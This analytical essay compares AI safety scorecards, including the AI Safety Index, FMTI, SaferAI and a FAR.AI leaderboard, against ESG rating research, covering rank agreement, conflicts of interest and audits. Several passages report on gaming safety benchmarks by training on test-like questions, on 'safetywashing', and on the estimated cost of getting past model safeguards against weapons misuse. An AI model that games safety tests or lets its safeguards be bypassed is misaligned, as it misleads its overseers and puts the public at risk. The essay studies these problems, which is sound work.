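Competition is the obvious explanation, since two of the revised frameworks refer to it. In June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The new laws may also have contributed, because once a regulator can punish a company for breaking its published framework, the company has a reason to remove any promise it might not keep.

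The panel's grades gave the companies little reason to keep their commitments. Reviewers called the retreat deeply troubling and wrote that Anthropic's part in it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The frameworks had become more detailed in other respects, which apparently outweighed the withdrawn promise. A manager looking at those grades could reasonably conclude that a company can withdraw its most demanding commitment without penalty if it documents everything else.

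The retreat might have gone further without the index, but any fear of a bad grade was weaker than these companies' fear of losing to a competitor.

### Would the conditions that worked for polluters work here?

The studies of KLD's ratings suggest that polluters cut emissions most where regulators were monitoring them and improvements cost little. American AI developers now face regulators too, and the institute lists improvements that it says would take "relatively modest effort". The table tracks some of its July 2025 recommendations over the following year.

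| Advice in July 2025 | Companies advised | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic published part of its policy |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework | xAI | published, though reviewers found it weak |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | neither did |
| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | all seven | no credible plan, in the panel's view |

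Companies often failed to adopt even inexpensive recommendations, and they adopted expensive ones less often. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. Such "uplift" trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI's help. A year later, reviewers found that no company had run one for the flagship model under assessment, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Between 2024 and 2026, four developers also reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Defence contracts offer a financial incentive that a better grade doesn't.

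AI also has no equivalent of the toxic emissions register that the KLD studies relied on. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the authorities, and New York will soon do the same. These reports may eventually help, but the legal definition covers rare events, such as the theft of a model that leads to someone's death or injury. With nine companies and perhaps a handful of reports a year, researchers would struggle to detect any change that wasn't large.

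### Who acts on an AI grade

Tegmark said that the Future of Life Institute launched its index "to give the public a clear picture" of where developers stand (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The grades attract attention. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described the December 2025 report card as unflattering to tech companies. But attention changes a company's conduct only if someone the company depends on acts on the grades.

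Customers have limited use for a developer's overall grade in the AI Safety Index. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether the model will leak data or give wrong advice. The index averages these risks with lobbying, support for outside research and plans for controlling superhuman systems, which have little effect on the bank's own risk. Investors have even less reason to respond to the grade. Funds sold shares after MSCI downgrades mainly because their mandates refer to MSCI's ratings, but no fund is known to have a mandate tied to the AI Safety Index.

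Employees are a more promising audience for the grades. They are hard to replace, many of them care about safety, and they can tell whether a company follows its own policies. Insiders forced OpenAI to address its exit agreements. Staff may also take stronger public positions than their employers. Six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, but no corporate leader at those companies did. If Tegmark is right about internal discussions, employees are probably the ones bringing up the grades. A survey of people who accept or refuse jobs at these companies could check whether they know and care about the grades.

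Legislators may be the most important audience for the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. When the second edition came out, Tegmark said the findings showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working". The index could succeed with that audience even if every company ignored it, if persistently low grades helped persuade lawmakers to act. Whether they have persuaded any is unknown. A company may also get a better grade just by obeying the law, because the 2026 grading sheets list the relevant provisions of state laws and the European code beside the indicators. The institute could easily mistake that improvement for its own achievement.

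#### Testing the effect properly

No study of the AI Safety Index appears to have used a comparison group. The dates above can rule out the index as a cause in some cases, such as OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, but they can't show that it caused any change. There are also too few ungraded developers to compare with the graded ones.

The institute could get around this with a randomized experiment. Suppose it wrote six recommendations for each of nine companies and published a random 27 of the 54. Six months later, outside reviewers who didn't know which ones were public would check which the companies had followed. If the companies had followed 12 of the published recommendations and 5 of the unpublished ones, the difference would be hard to attribute to a new law or a rival's product, since those would affect both groups alike.

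Companies might guess some of the withheld advice by reading what their competitors received, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The institute would also have to exclude urgent advice from the experiment, because withholding advice about a serious danger would be indefensible. That restricts the experiment to modest improvements, but an index seems most likely to influence those.

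### First place and absolute safety

Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions, but the July 2026 panel also criticised it severely. The Future of Life Institute said several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds ever better AI, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. The institute also urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause.

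The ranking and the criticism are compatible because Anthropic can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe. Its score of 2.66 is far below an A. The panel gave it a D+ for existential safety, and one reviewer called its plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute also said that even the strongest companies remain far from adequate.

But averaging makes the overall grade a poor guide to absolute safety. Anthropic's D+ in existential safety is worth between 1.3 and 1.7 points, and that domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic had scored zero there, its overall score would have dropped by at most 0.28, to 2.38, and it would still have had a C+ and come first. In theory, the company could have had no plan for the risk that most worries the institute and kept the same overall grade and rank.

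If the institute instead gave each company its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This would help a legislator decide whether developers need stricter oversight, since one missing safeguard can be enough to cause a disaster. It would be less useful to an engineer choosing between job offers, who needs to know which employer is better. It would also give a company no credit for improving anything except its weakest area. Publishing the lowest grade beside the average would serve both readers and make it harder for a developer to advertise first place as proof of safety.

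## How far AI scorecards agree with one another

ESG raters contradict one another so often that a company can usually find one that gives it a good rating. AI developers also have several scorecards to choose from. If these scorecards ranked developers in much the same order, a company would find it harder to dismiss a poor grade as one rater's opinion.

### Three more scorecards

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only the text of developers' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's team scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. Scores on each criterion run from 0% to 100%, and firm commitments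 ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 51%, so a company at the median could nearly triple its score by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

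SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The team disclosed this, but it is still awkward for a rater. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework that the company replaced in February 2026, so the score doesn't reflect the weaker promise to pause in the new one. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026.

A company can also score well on a framework that it doesn't follow. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds that xAI included in its draft framework but left out of the final version.

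AI Lab Watch covered more of what companies do, but it relied on one person's judgement. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that he thought developers should take to prevent a catastrophe, then scored seven companies using public information. Anthropic scored highest, at 27%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. According to the study, the commitments were poorly designed because nobody set up a way to monitor them and the wording was often too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise.

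The table shows the companies that at least three of the five scorecards cover. UC Berkeley researchers also assessed risk management at several of them in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

| Company | FMTI 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% | 60% or more |
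| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 20% | 20% | 60% or more |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 21% | 5% | 60% or more |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% | 3% | 60% or more |
| Amazon | 39 | – | 18% | – | 60% or more |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | 16% | 3% | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | – | 1% | – |

Microsoft scores at least 60% on one scorecard and 3% on another. The gap mostly reflects how much each rater demands, since keeping a vague promise is easier than preparing for a catastrophe. The order of the companies is therefore more informative than the size of their scores.

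Scorecards can also rank the same company very differently. IBM came first on the FMTI. Among the companies that signed the White House commitments, it must have ranked seventh or lower, because the top six were all Forum members and IBM is not one.

### Comparing two rankings

Eight developers appear in both the 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one developer and Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud as another. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

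The calculation ranks the eight companies on each scorecard and squares the difference between each company's two ranks. Mistral's FMTI score of 18 comes from Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | Safety Index score | Safety Index rank | Difference, $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
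| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 18. With $n = 8$ companies, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.79$$

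If two raters ordered eight companies at random, a correlation this high would occur about 1.4% of the time. The two scorecards put 5 of the 28 pairs of companies (18%) in opposite orders. For a typical pair of ESG raters, the figure is about 32%, so the AI scorecards look more consistent with each other on this measure.

Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places on both scorecards. Among the other five companies, the correlation between the scorecards is only 0.20. Meta or Alibaba can learn from either scorecard that it trails the top three, but not reliably which of the other four companies it is ahead of.

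DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the total squared rank difference of 18. Without DeepSeek the correlation rises to 0.93, and without Anthropic it falls to 0.68. If DeepSeek had scored two points lower on the FMTI, it would have ranked behind Meta and the correlation would have risen to 0.86. If these eight companies were a random sample from a larger industry, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

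Timing also matters, because the FMTI assessed models current in May 2025, about a year before the Safety Index team finished collecting evidence. The December 2025 edition of the Safety Index is closer in date and shares seven companies with the FMTI, and the correlation between the two is 0.71. The main exception is xAI, which ranked fourth of the seven on safety and last on transparency.

But the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scores between 0.98 and 1.17 in that edition. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers could produce a gap of about 0.19 by chance. Treating the four as tied raises the correlation to 0.87.

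### Why agreement may mean little

Both scorecards rely heavily on the same company documents, such as model cards and technical reports, so a company that publishes little loses points on both, however careful it is in private. SaferAI used to consider all public documents but switched to frameworks alone, partly because the broader approach favoured large companies that publish more.

Seventeen of the FMTI's 100 indicators cover a model's risks, the developer's measures against them, and monitoring after release. These allow a rough check of whether the two scorecards agree about safety or only about openness. If the scorecards agree about safety, scores on these 17 indicators should match the Safety Index more closely than scores on all 100 do.

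The 17 indicators match the July 2026 Safety Index less closely than the full FMTI does, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.79. In the subdomain scores published by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI totals 12 on these indicators, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Mistral 4, Meta 3, DeepSeek 2, and Alibaba and xAI 0. Adding the five indicators on protections for customers and outside developers raises the correlation only to 0.71.

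Mistral accounts for most of the mismatch, ranking fourth on these questions and last on the Safety Index. The comparison is too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the idea that both scorecards partly measure how much a company publishes.

#### Borrowed indicators

The Safety Index also takes material directly from two of the other scorecards. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's domain on safety frameworks, and Stein-Perlman's list of published safety research for its domain on existential safety. In 2026 the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring.

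Five developers have frameworks that both the reviewers and SaferAI cover. The two rank these developers in the same order, except that the reviewers place Google DeepMind above Meta, which gives a correlation of 0.90. The overall Safety Index and AI Lab Watch have six companies in common, and the correlation between them is 0.94.

These are not independent confirmation. If SaferAI's team had overlooked a passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers might never have seen it either. But the institute's borrowing from SaferAI may have had little effect on the order. The FMTI, whose scores the institute did not borrow, also has a correlation of 0.90 with the Safety Index for the same five companies. With so few companies, several explanations would predict nearly the same ranking.

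#### Agreement inside the panel

Nobody outside the institute can check how far the Safety Index's own reviewers agree, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company would average 2.0, a C, if all four reviewers gave it a C, or if two gave it an A and two gave it an F. The first C would deserve much more trust than the second, but they would look the same in the published table.

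The FMTI team reports how often its two markers agreed before discussing their differences. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two colleagues then reviewed the results. This check is weaker than scoring everything twice from scratch, because people who can see an existing score tend to stay close to it. But SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them.

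### What explains the remaining differences

Berg and colleagues sorted disagreement among ESG ratings into scope, measurement and weight, and their method also helps with AI scorecards. A full calculation would require the weights that each Safety Index reviewer had in mind, which the institute doesn't collect, but individual cases show all three kinds of disagreement.

DeepSeek ranks high on the FMTI partly because the FMTI includes nine questions on computing resources, while the Safety Index has no indicator on how much computing power a developer used. DeepSeek earned four of the nine points, more than any developer except IBM and Writer, and Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. Without those questions, DeepSeek would have 28 points and Meta 29, and the correlation between the two scorecards would rise from 0.79 to 0.86.

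Mistral's complaint to Axios that the Safety Index penalises open models is also about scope. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). A company that lets anyone download its model can hardly prevent that. But this is one of 37 indicators, and Alibaba, which also releases open models, ranks well above Mistral. Mistral's lack of a safety framework probably lowered its score more.

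The two scorecards measure the security of model weights differently. Eight of the 13 companies on the FMTI, including Anthropic and Google, earned the point for describing how they prevent theft. Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies were preparing to resist the world's most capable hackers, and gave Anthropic 3%, Google DeepMind 5% and every other company zero. These results are compatible, because a company can clearly describe security measures that a foreign intelligence agency could still defeat.

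The White House study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about the security of their model weights by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say the FMTI result is better partly because the index led some companies to disclose more. That is modest evidence that a scorecard can change disclosure, but it does not show whether the weights became more secure.

Small changes in wording can also affect scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) used criteria with the same numbering as SaferAI's. One criterion was whether a company defined its risk tolerance for "most" risks, but in SaferAI's later paper it was "all" risks. All five companies on the earlier sheet scored lower on risk analysis in the later paper, with Meta falling from 36% to 27%. Some of the companies had revised their frameworks in between, so the stricter wording may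 explain only part of the fall.

Weights decide which of Meta and Google DeepMind comes out ahead at SaferAI.

| SaferAI's group of criteria | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 20% | 27% |
| Governance | 15% | 11% |
| Average, all groups equal | 21.25% | 20.25% |
| Average, treating risks counted twice | 21.0% | 21.6% |

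Meta leads by one point when the groups count equally, but Google DeepMind leads when the treatment of risks counts double. Someone who cares mainly about the safeguards a company promises could reasonably prefer the second average. Stelling and colleagues instead emphasise scope in explaining why other scorecards put Google DeepMind further ahead. Those scorecards also credit safety research and model cards, whereas SaferAI credits only explicit commitments. Google DeepMind's framework also has more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

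### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks should avoid some of these problems, because a rater can test a model without relying on what the company says about itself. Four of the nine indicators in the Safety Index's domain on current harms are benchmark results, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests and stays honest under pressure. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, these four would make up about 7% of the overall grade.

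Benchmark results can matter more to a company with low grades elsewhere. Alibaba's best grade in July 2026 was a C- for current harms, and reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected". Mistral got an F in the same domain, and the institute advised it to improve its weak benchmark results. If Mistral matched Alibaba's C-, its overall score would rise from 0.33 to as much as 0.61, and it would overtake DeepSeek.

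Mistral could improve its results on safety tests by making its models safer or by training them on similar questions. Outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. None of the 13 companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, and only IBM published enough for others to reproduce its risk tests.

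#### When safety scores rise with ability

A safety score can also improve without gaming or any work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, into one capability score. Then they calculated how closely that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark.

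"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks are highly correlated with general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, then capability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in safety scores. The other 19% comes from everything else, including deliberate work on safety and random error. KLD's environmental ratings had a similar weakness, since they barely improved forecasts of pollution.

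A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate, since a more capable model may really give fewer false answers, and its users benefit whatever the reason. But the score is then a poor measure of the developer's effort on safety, and greater capability can create dangers that the benchmark doesn't cover, such as help with cyberattacks. The paper recommends that safety research concentrate on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capability.

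Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, so their correlations may not hold for the models the Safety Index now grades. For instance, a benchmark barely distinguishes between leading models once they all score close to 100%. Repeating the analysis on current models would show which of the index's four benchmarks still add information.

The 2026 panel also had doubts about benchmarks. Reviewers described passing them as "basic functionality" and noted that serious harm occurs despite high scores, pointing to lawsuits that blame chatbots from leading developers for users' suicides. They lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark results because of such incidents, so training a model for the tests would not guarantee a good grade. One reviewer also worried about "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than rivals' when the differences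 on the largest risks are marginal.

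## Whether independent raters and checked evidence make ratings more reliable

Some of the faults in ratings look fixable. A rater could stop doing business with the companies it rates, and it could ask for proof instead of taking their word. Lawmakers have begun to address both problems with rules on conflicts of interest for ESG raters and disclosure duties for AI developers.

### Raters with something else to sell

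ESG raters earn most of their money from investors, while credit raters charge the companies they rate and can lose a customer by giving a harsh rating. In 2019, the credit rater Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P, another credit rater, bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings arm. That gave both ESG businesses an owner with a reason to please the companies that pay it for credit ratings.

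Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings*, compared companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings with companies that did not, before and after the two agencies bought ESG raters. They used ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics as a benchmark, since these should also have risen if the clients had really improved. Across more than 25,000 ratings, the clients' ESG ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation, enough to lift a company from the 50th percentile of a bell curve to about the 57th. A 2022 version of the study found a rise of 1.3 points at Moody's and 2.0 points at S&P, or 4% and 6.7% of each rater's average score, according to The Business Times' *Credit ratings clients of Moody's, S&P had better ESG scores*.

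Favouritism explains the higher ESG ratings of Moody's and S&P's credit clients better than two innocent explanations do. The ratings rose more for companies that did more business with the credit rater. Both sides also gained, as the clients issued more green bonds (bonds that pay for environmental projects) and Moody's and S&P kept more of their credit-rating business. One innocent explanation is that Moody's and S&P learn private information about their credit clients, which might have justified higher ratings. But that information should have made the ratings better at predicting later news about the companies' ESG records, and they became worse at it. The other is that the new owners might have changed the method in a way that favoured companies with large reporting departments, which are probably also the most likely to buy credit ratings. That fits poorly with the finding that ratings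 rose less at clients with more transparent ESG disclosures.

Shared ownership also seems to affect ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that when a change in a rater's ownership gave it a large shareholder in common with a company, the company's rating from that rater rose while its ratings from others stayed the same. Some of the rise came from favourable but unimportant information that reached the rater through the shared owner. Companies with high ratings of this kind often performed worse later.

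These biases are real but fairly small compared with the ordinary disagreement among raters. Berg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.54 between two raters' scores. At that correlation, the gap between their standardized scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.54) = 0.96. Raters favour their credit clients by less than a fifth of that on average. Removing every commercial tie would make ratings fairer, but raters would still disagree almost as often.

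### The new rules for ESG raters

The European Union's Regulation 2024/3005 requires ESG raters to be independent of "all political and economic influences or constraints". A rater may not also sell consulting, credit ratings or audits. It must keep employees away from a rating if employment or other ties to the company compromise their independence. It must give the company at least two full working days to point out factual errors before first issuing a rating.

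The ban on selling other services applies to each legal entity, not to a whole corporate group, so Moody's may still own both a credit rater and an ESG rater. This is a serious limitation because the bias that Li and colleagues found came through a parent company. The regulation also requires raters to stop their business interests from affecting their ratings, but a supervisor looking at one company's file would struggle to spot a few extra points. Researchers found that bias only by comparing thousands of companies. They could repeat the comparison with ratings from before and after the regulation took effect. If the regulation works, the clients' advantage should shrink.

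The regulation has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters already in business had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to the law firm Linklaters. They may keep operating while ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, considers their applications. In August, ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) contained 13 raters, all under a temporary scheme for small firms. For up to three years, the scheme exempts them from the ban on selling consulting.

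Britain is about two years behind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules in November 2026 (*PS26/22*, 2026). Raters can apply for authorisation from June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The rules cover conflicts of interest, governance and transparency, and apply to ratings likely to influence an investment decision. They apply to raters based in Britain even if the ratings are free (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*).

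Neither regime prescribes what a rater should measure. The EU regulation treats a variety of methods as good for users and competition, so a rater can keep rewarding policies over emissions as long as it explains this. The EU also wants raters that combine environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores to publish the weight of each. This will give investors limited help, because weights account for only 6% of the disagreement among ESG raters and don't show which rater measured a company correctly.

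### Conflicts of interest at AI scorecards

These rules would probably not apply to the main AI scorecards even if a court decided that AI safety was a governance matter. The European Union exempts non-profits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, unless they charge companies or users. The exemption makes sense for commercial conflicts of interest, since an organisation that sells nothing has no customers to please, but it makes less sense for political conflicts, which a non-profit can still have.

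The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. Two of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index also measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on banning superintelligence, which the institute organised.

A company that answers the survey gives the public more information, which makes the survey easy to defend. The statement is harder to justify as a measure of safety, because a developer could test its models carefully and still think a ban is bad policy.

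Neither indicator can have affected the July 2026 ranking much. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, a company with full marks on both would score 2 × 4.3/60 = 0.14 points more overall than one with zero on both. That is less than the smallest gap between neighbouring companies in the top five, which was 0.27 points. But the survey could have decided the order of two lower-ranked companies, because Z.ai answered it and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

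The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard is having outside experts give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", used the same search rules for every company, and published the evidence the experts read. But the institute still picks the panel and decides what evidence it sees. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. This role doesn't tie her to any rated company, and campaigners can know a lot about the companies they criticise, but it matters if someone cites the low grades as independent evidence for regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether campaigners on the panel grade more harshly than professors.

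A generally harsh panel would lower every company's grade without changing their order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades themselves. Even the ranking could be affected if reviewers favoured companies that share the institute's views, since one indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. The institute's 2026 survey asks developers to describe their outside testers' financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. The institute could publish a similar declaration for each of its own reviewers with little effort.

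The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) had a more conventional conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 edition, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this in a first-page footnote. They add that all scores were final before he started, that he had no part in the project afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

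The footnote says when he started at Google but not when he began discussing a job there, which is when a conflict would normally begin. There is no sign that Google benefited. Its score fell by 6 points from the previous edition, and anyone can compare its published answers with its marks. A simple rule for the next edition would require team members to report job talks with a rated company and stop scoring it from that day.

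An ESG rater covered by the full EU regulation could not sell a company advice on managing its risks and also rate the result. SaferAI comes closest to doing this, because it helped write the G42 framework that it later rated.

### Evidence that somebody has checked

KLD's analysts could check companies against the Toxics Release Inventory, a reliable source, but KLD still wasn't a reliable rater. Researchers used the inventory to find how little KLD's ratings added. The Future of Life Institute has no such record of AI developers' conduct, so it has to take their official reports as true.

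New laws may partly fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks. That ban gives raters more reason to believe a company's statements, but California has no inspectors who visit AI developers the way the Environmental Protection Agency's inspectors visit factories.

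The incident reports will help raters less. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so raters will see that incidents happened but not which companies had them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Faster reporting helps officials in an emergency but doesn't help raters who can't read the reports.

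Audits could add much more, because an auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its safety team approved a release. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Companies are also due to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The table shows what each source might let a rater check.

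| Source | What a rater could check | What it still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | whether a framework exists and what it promises | which company had an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | much the same, for developers covered in New York | whether the promises are strict enough |
| Illinois audits | whether a company kept its promises, if the findings are public | whether the promises are strict enough |
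| White House Accord auditors | whether internal controls work, if the findings are public | anything at companies that did not join |

How useful the audits are to a rater depends mostly on what becomes public. A one-line statement that a developer passed would be nearly useless, because every developer might pass. A list of the promises the auditor examined, with a result for each, would let a rater distinguish companies that keep strict promises from those that keep easy ones. Without that distinction, a company could benefit from promising less. For example, xAI's framework sets thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to decisions about release, so an auditor might find few promises in it that the company could break.

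Auditors also face the problem that Moody's and S&P had. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor can lose a customer by giving a harsh audit. A public body could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies, or by making developers change auditors every few years. An organisation that audits developers for money also shouldn't publish ratings of them.

Raters could make use of auditors without waiting for full reports. Suppose a developer gives a rater 100 answers, and the rater picks ten at random for the auditor to confirm. If 20 of the answers are false, the chance that all ten picks are true is

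$$\frac{80}{100} \times \frac{79}{99} \times \dots \times \frac{71}{91} \approx 0.095$$

The check would catch the company about 90% of the time, but only 42% of the time if just five answers were false. Spot checks therefore work much better against routine exaggeration than against a single important lie. For the few answers that matter most, such as whether a company tested a model before release, the rater should ask the auditor to confirm every one.

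### Rankings that test the models

Raters can test models themselves instead of relying on company statements. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, ranks four models by the estimated cost of getting past the safeguards that stop them from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it estimates that defeating them would cost more than $14,000. Getting past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300.

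The AI Safety Index and FAR.AI's ranking both place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, but they differ on how far behind Google DeepMind is. In July 2026 the index gave Google DeepMind a C, the same grade as OpenAI and far above xAI's F, while on FAR.AI's measure its model was much closer to xAI's. Both results can be right, because the index covers many things besides safeguards against misuse. A government worried about biological weapons would learn more from FAR.AI's ranking.

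FAR.AI also has ties to the companies. In 2025 it found weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The same two companies later ranked highest of the four developers. They may have done well because they fixed the problems, or because they learned what kinds of attack FAR.AI tends to try. A second group that had never worked with any of the four could repeat the ranking to settle which explanation is right.

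FAR.AI sensibly calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test can prove that a model is easy to break, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tried.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a broader ranking. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its Risk Index, which averages results from six tests of dangerous behaviour into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Averaging makes the models easy to compare but can hide one very bad result. A model that scored 10 on five tests and 70 on the sixth would average 20, the same as a model that scored 20 on all six, but the first would be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

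Direct tests can't show how a company makes its decisions or uses models it hasn't released. Audits could, so the two kinds of evidence work best together.

### Keeping or changing the questions

Raters also have to decide how often to change their indicators. Stable indicators allow comparisons over time, and Wan and colleagues say that the value of an index depends on repeated editions that show trends. But companies learn stable indicators and can prepare for them, and the indicators go out of date as the technology changes. Revising them can make editions harder to compare. New questions in the FMTI's 2025 edition, for example, made the fall in scores hard to interpret.

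In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and military uses of AI. This small change does little to distort comparisons between the editions. If a company deserved a B (3.0) on the seven older indicators of current harms and an F on both new ones, then with equal weights its grade in that domain would fall from 3.0 to 2.33, and its overall score would fall by 0.11. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52, so the new indicators can explain only a small part of its decline.

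But the institute can't remove the effect exactly, because its reviewers grade whole domains. It could solve this by asking them to grade each domain twice, with and without the new indicators.

How much change is desirable depends on what the rater wants companies to do. The FMTI aims to get companies to publish information, so it is good for them to know the questions in advance. Advance notice is riskier when a rater measures conduct, because a company that knows which safety test is coming can train its model for that test and neglect the rest.

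Such a rater could keep some questions fixed and draw others at random from a large pool, without telling companies which ones it will use. If scores rose by 20 points on the fixed questions but only 3 on the random ones, most of the rise would probably come from companies preparing for the questions they expected. A rise of 15 points on both would suggest genuine improvement.

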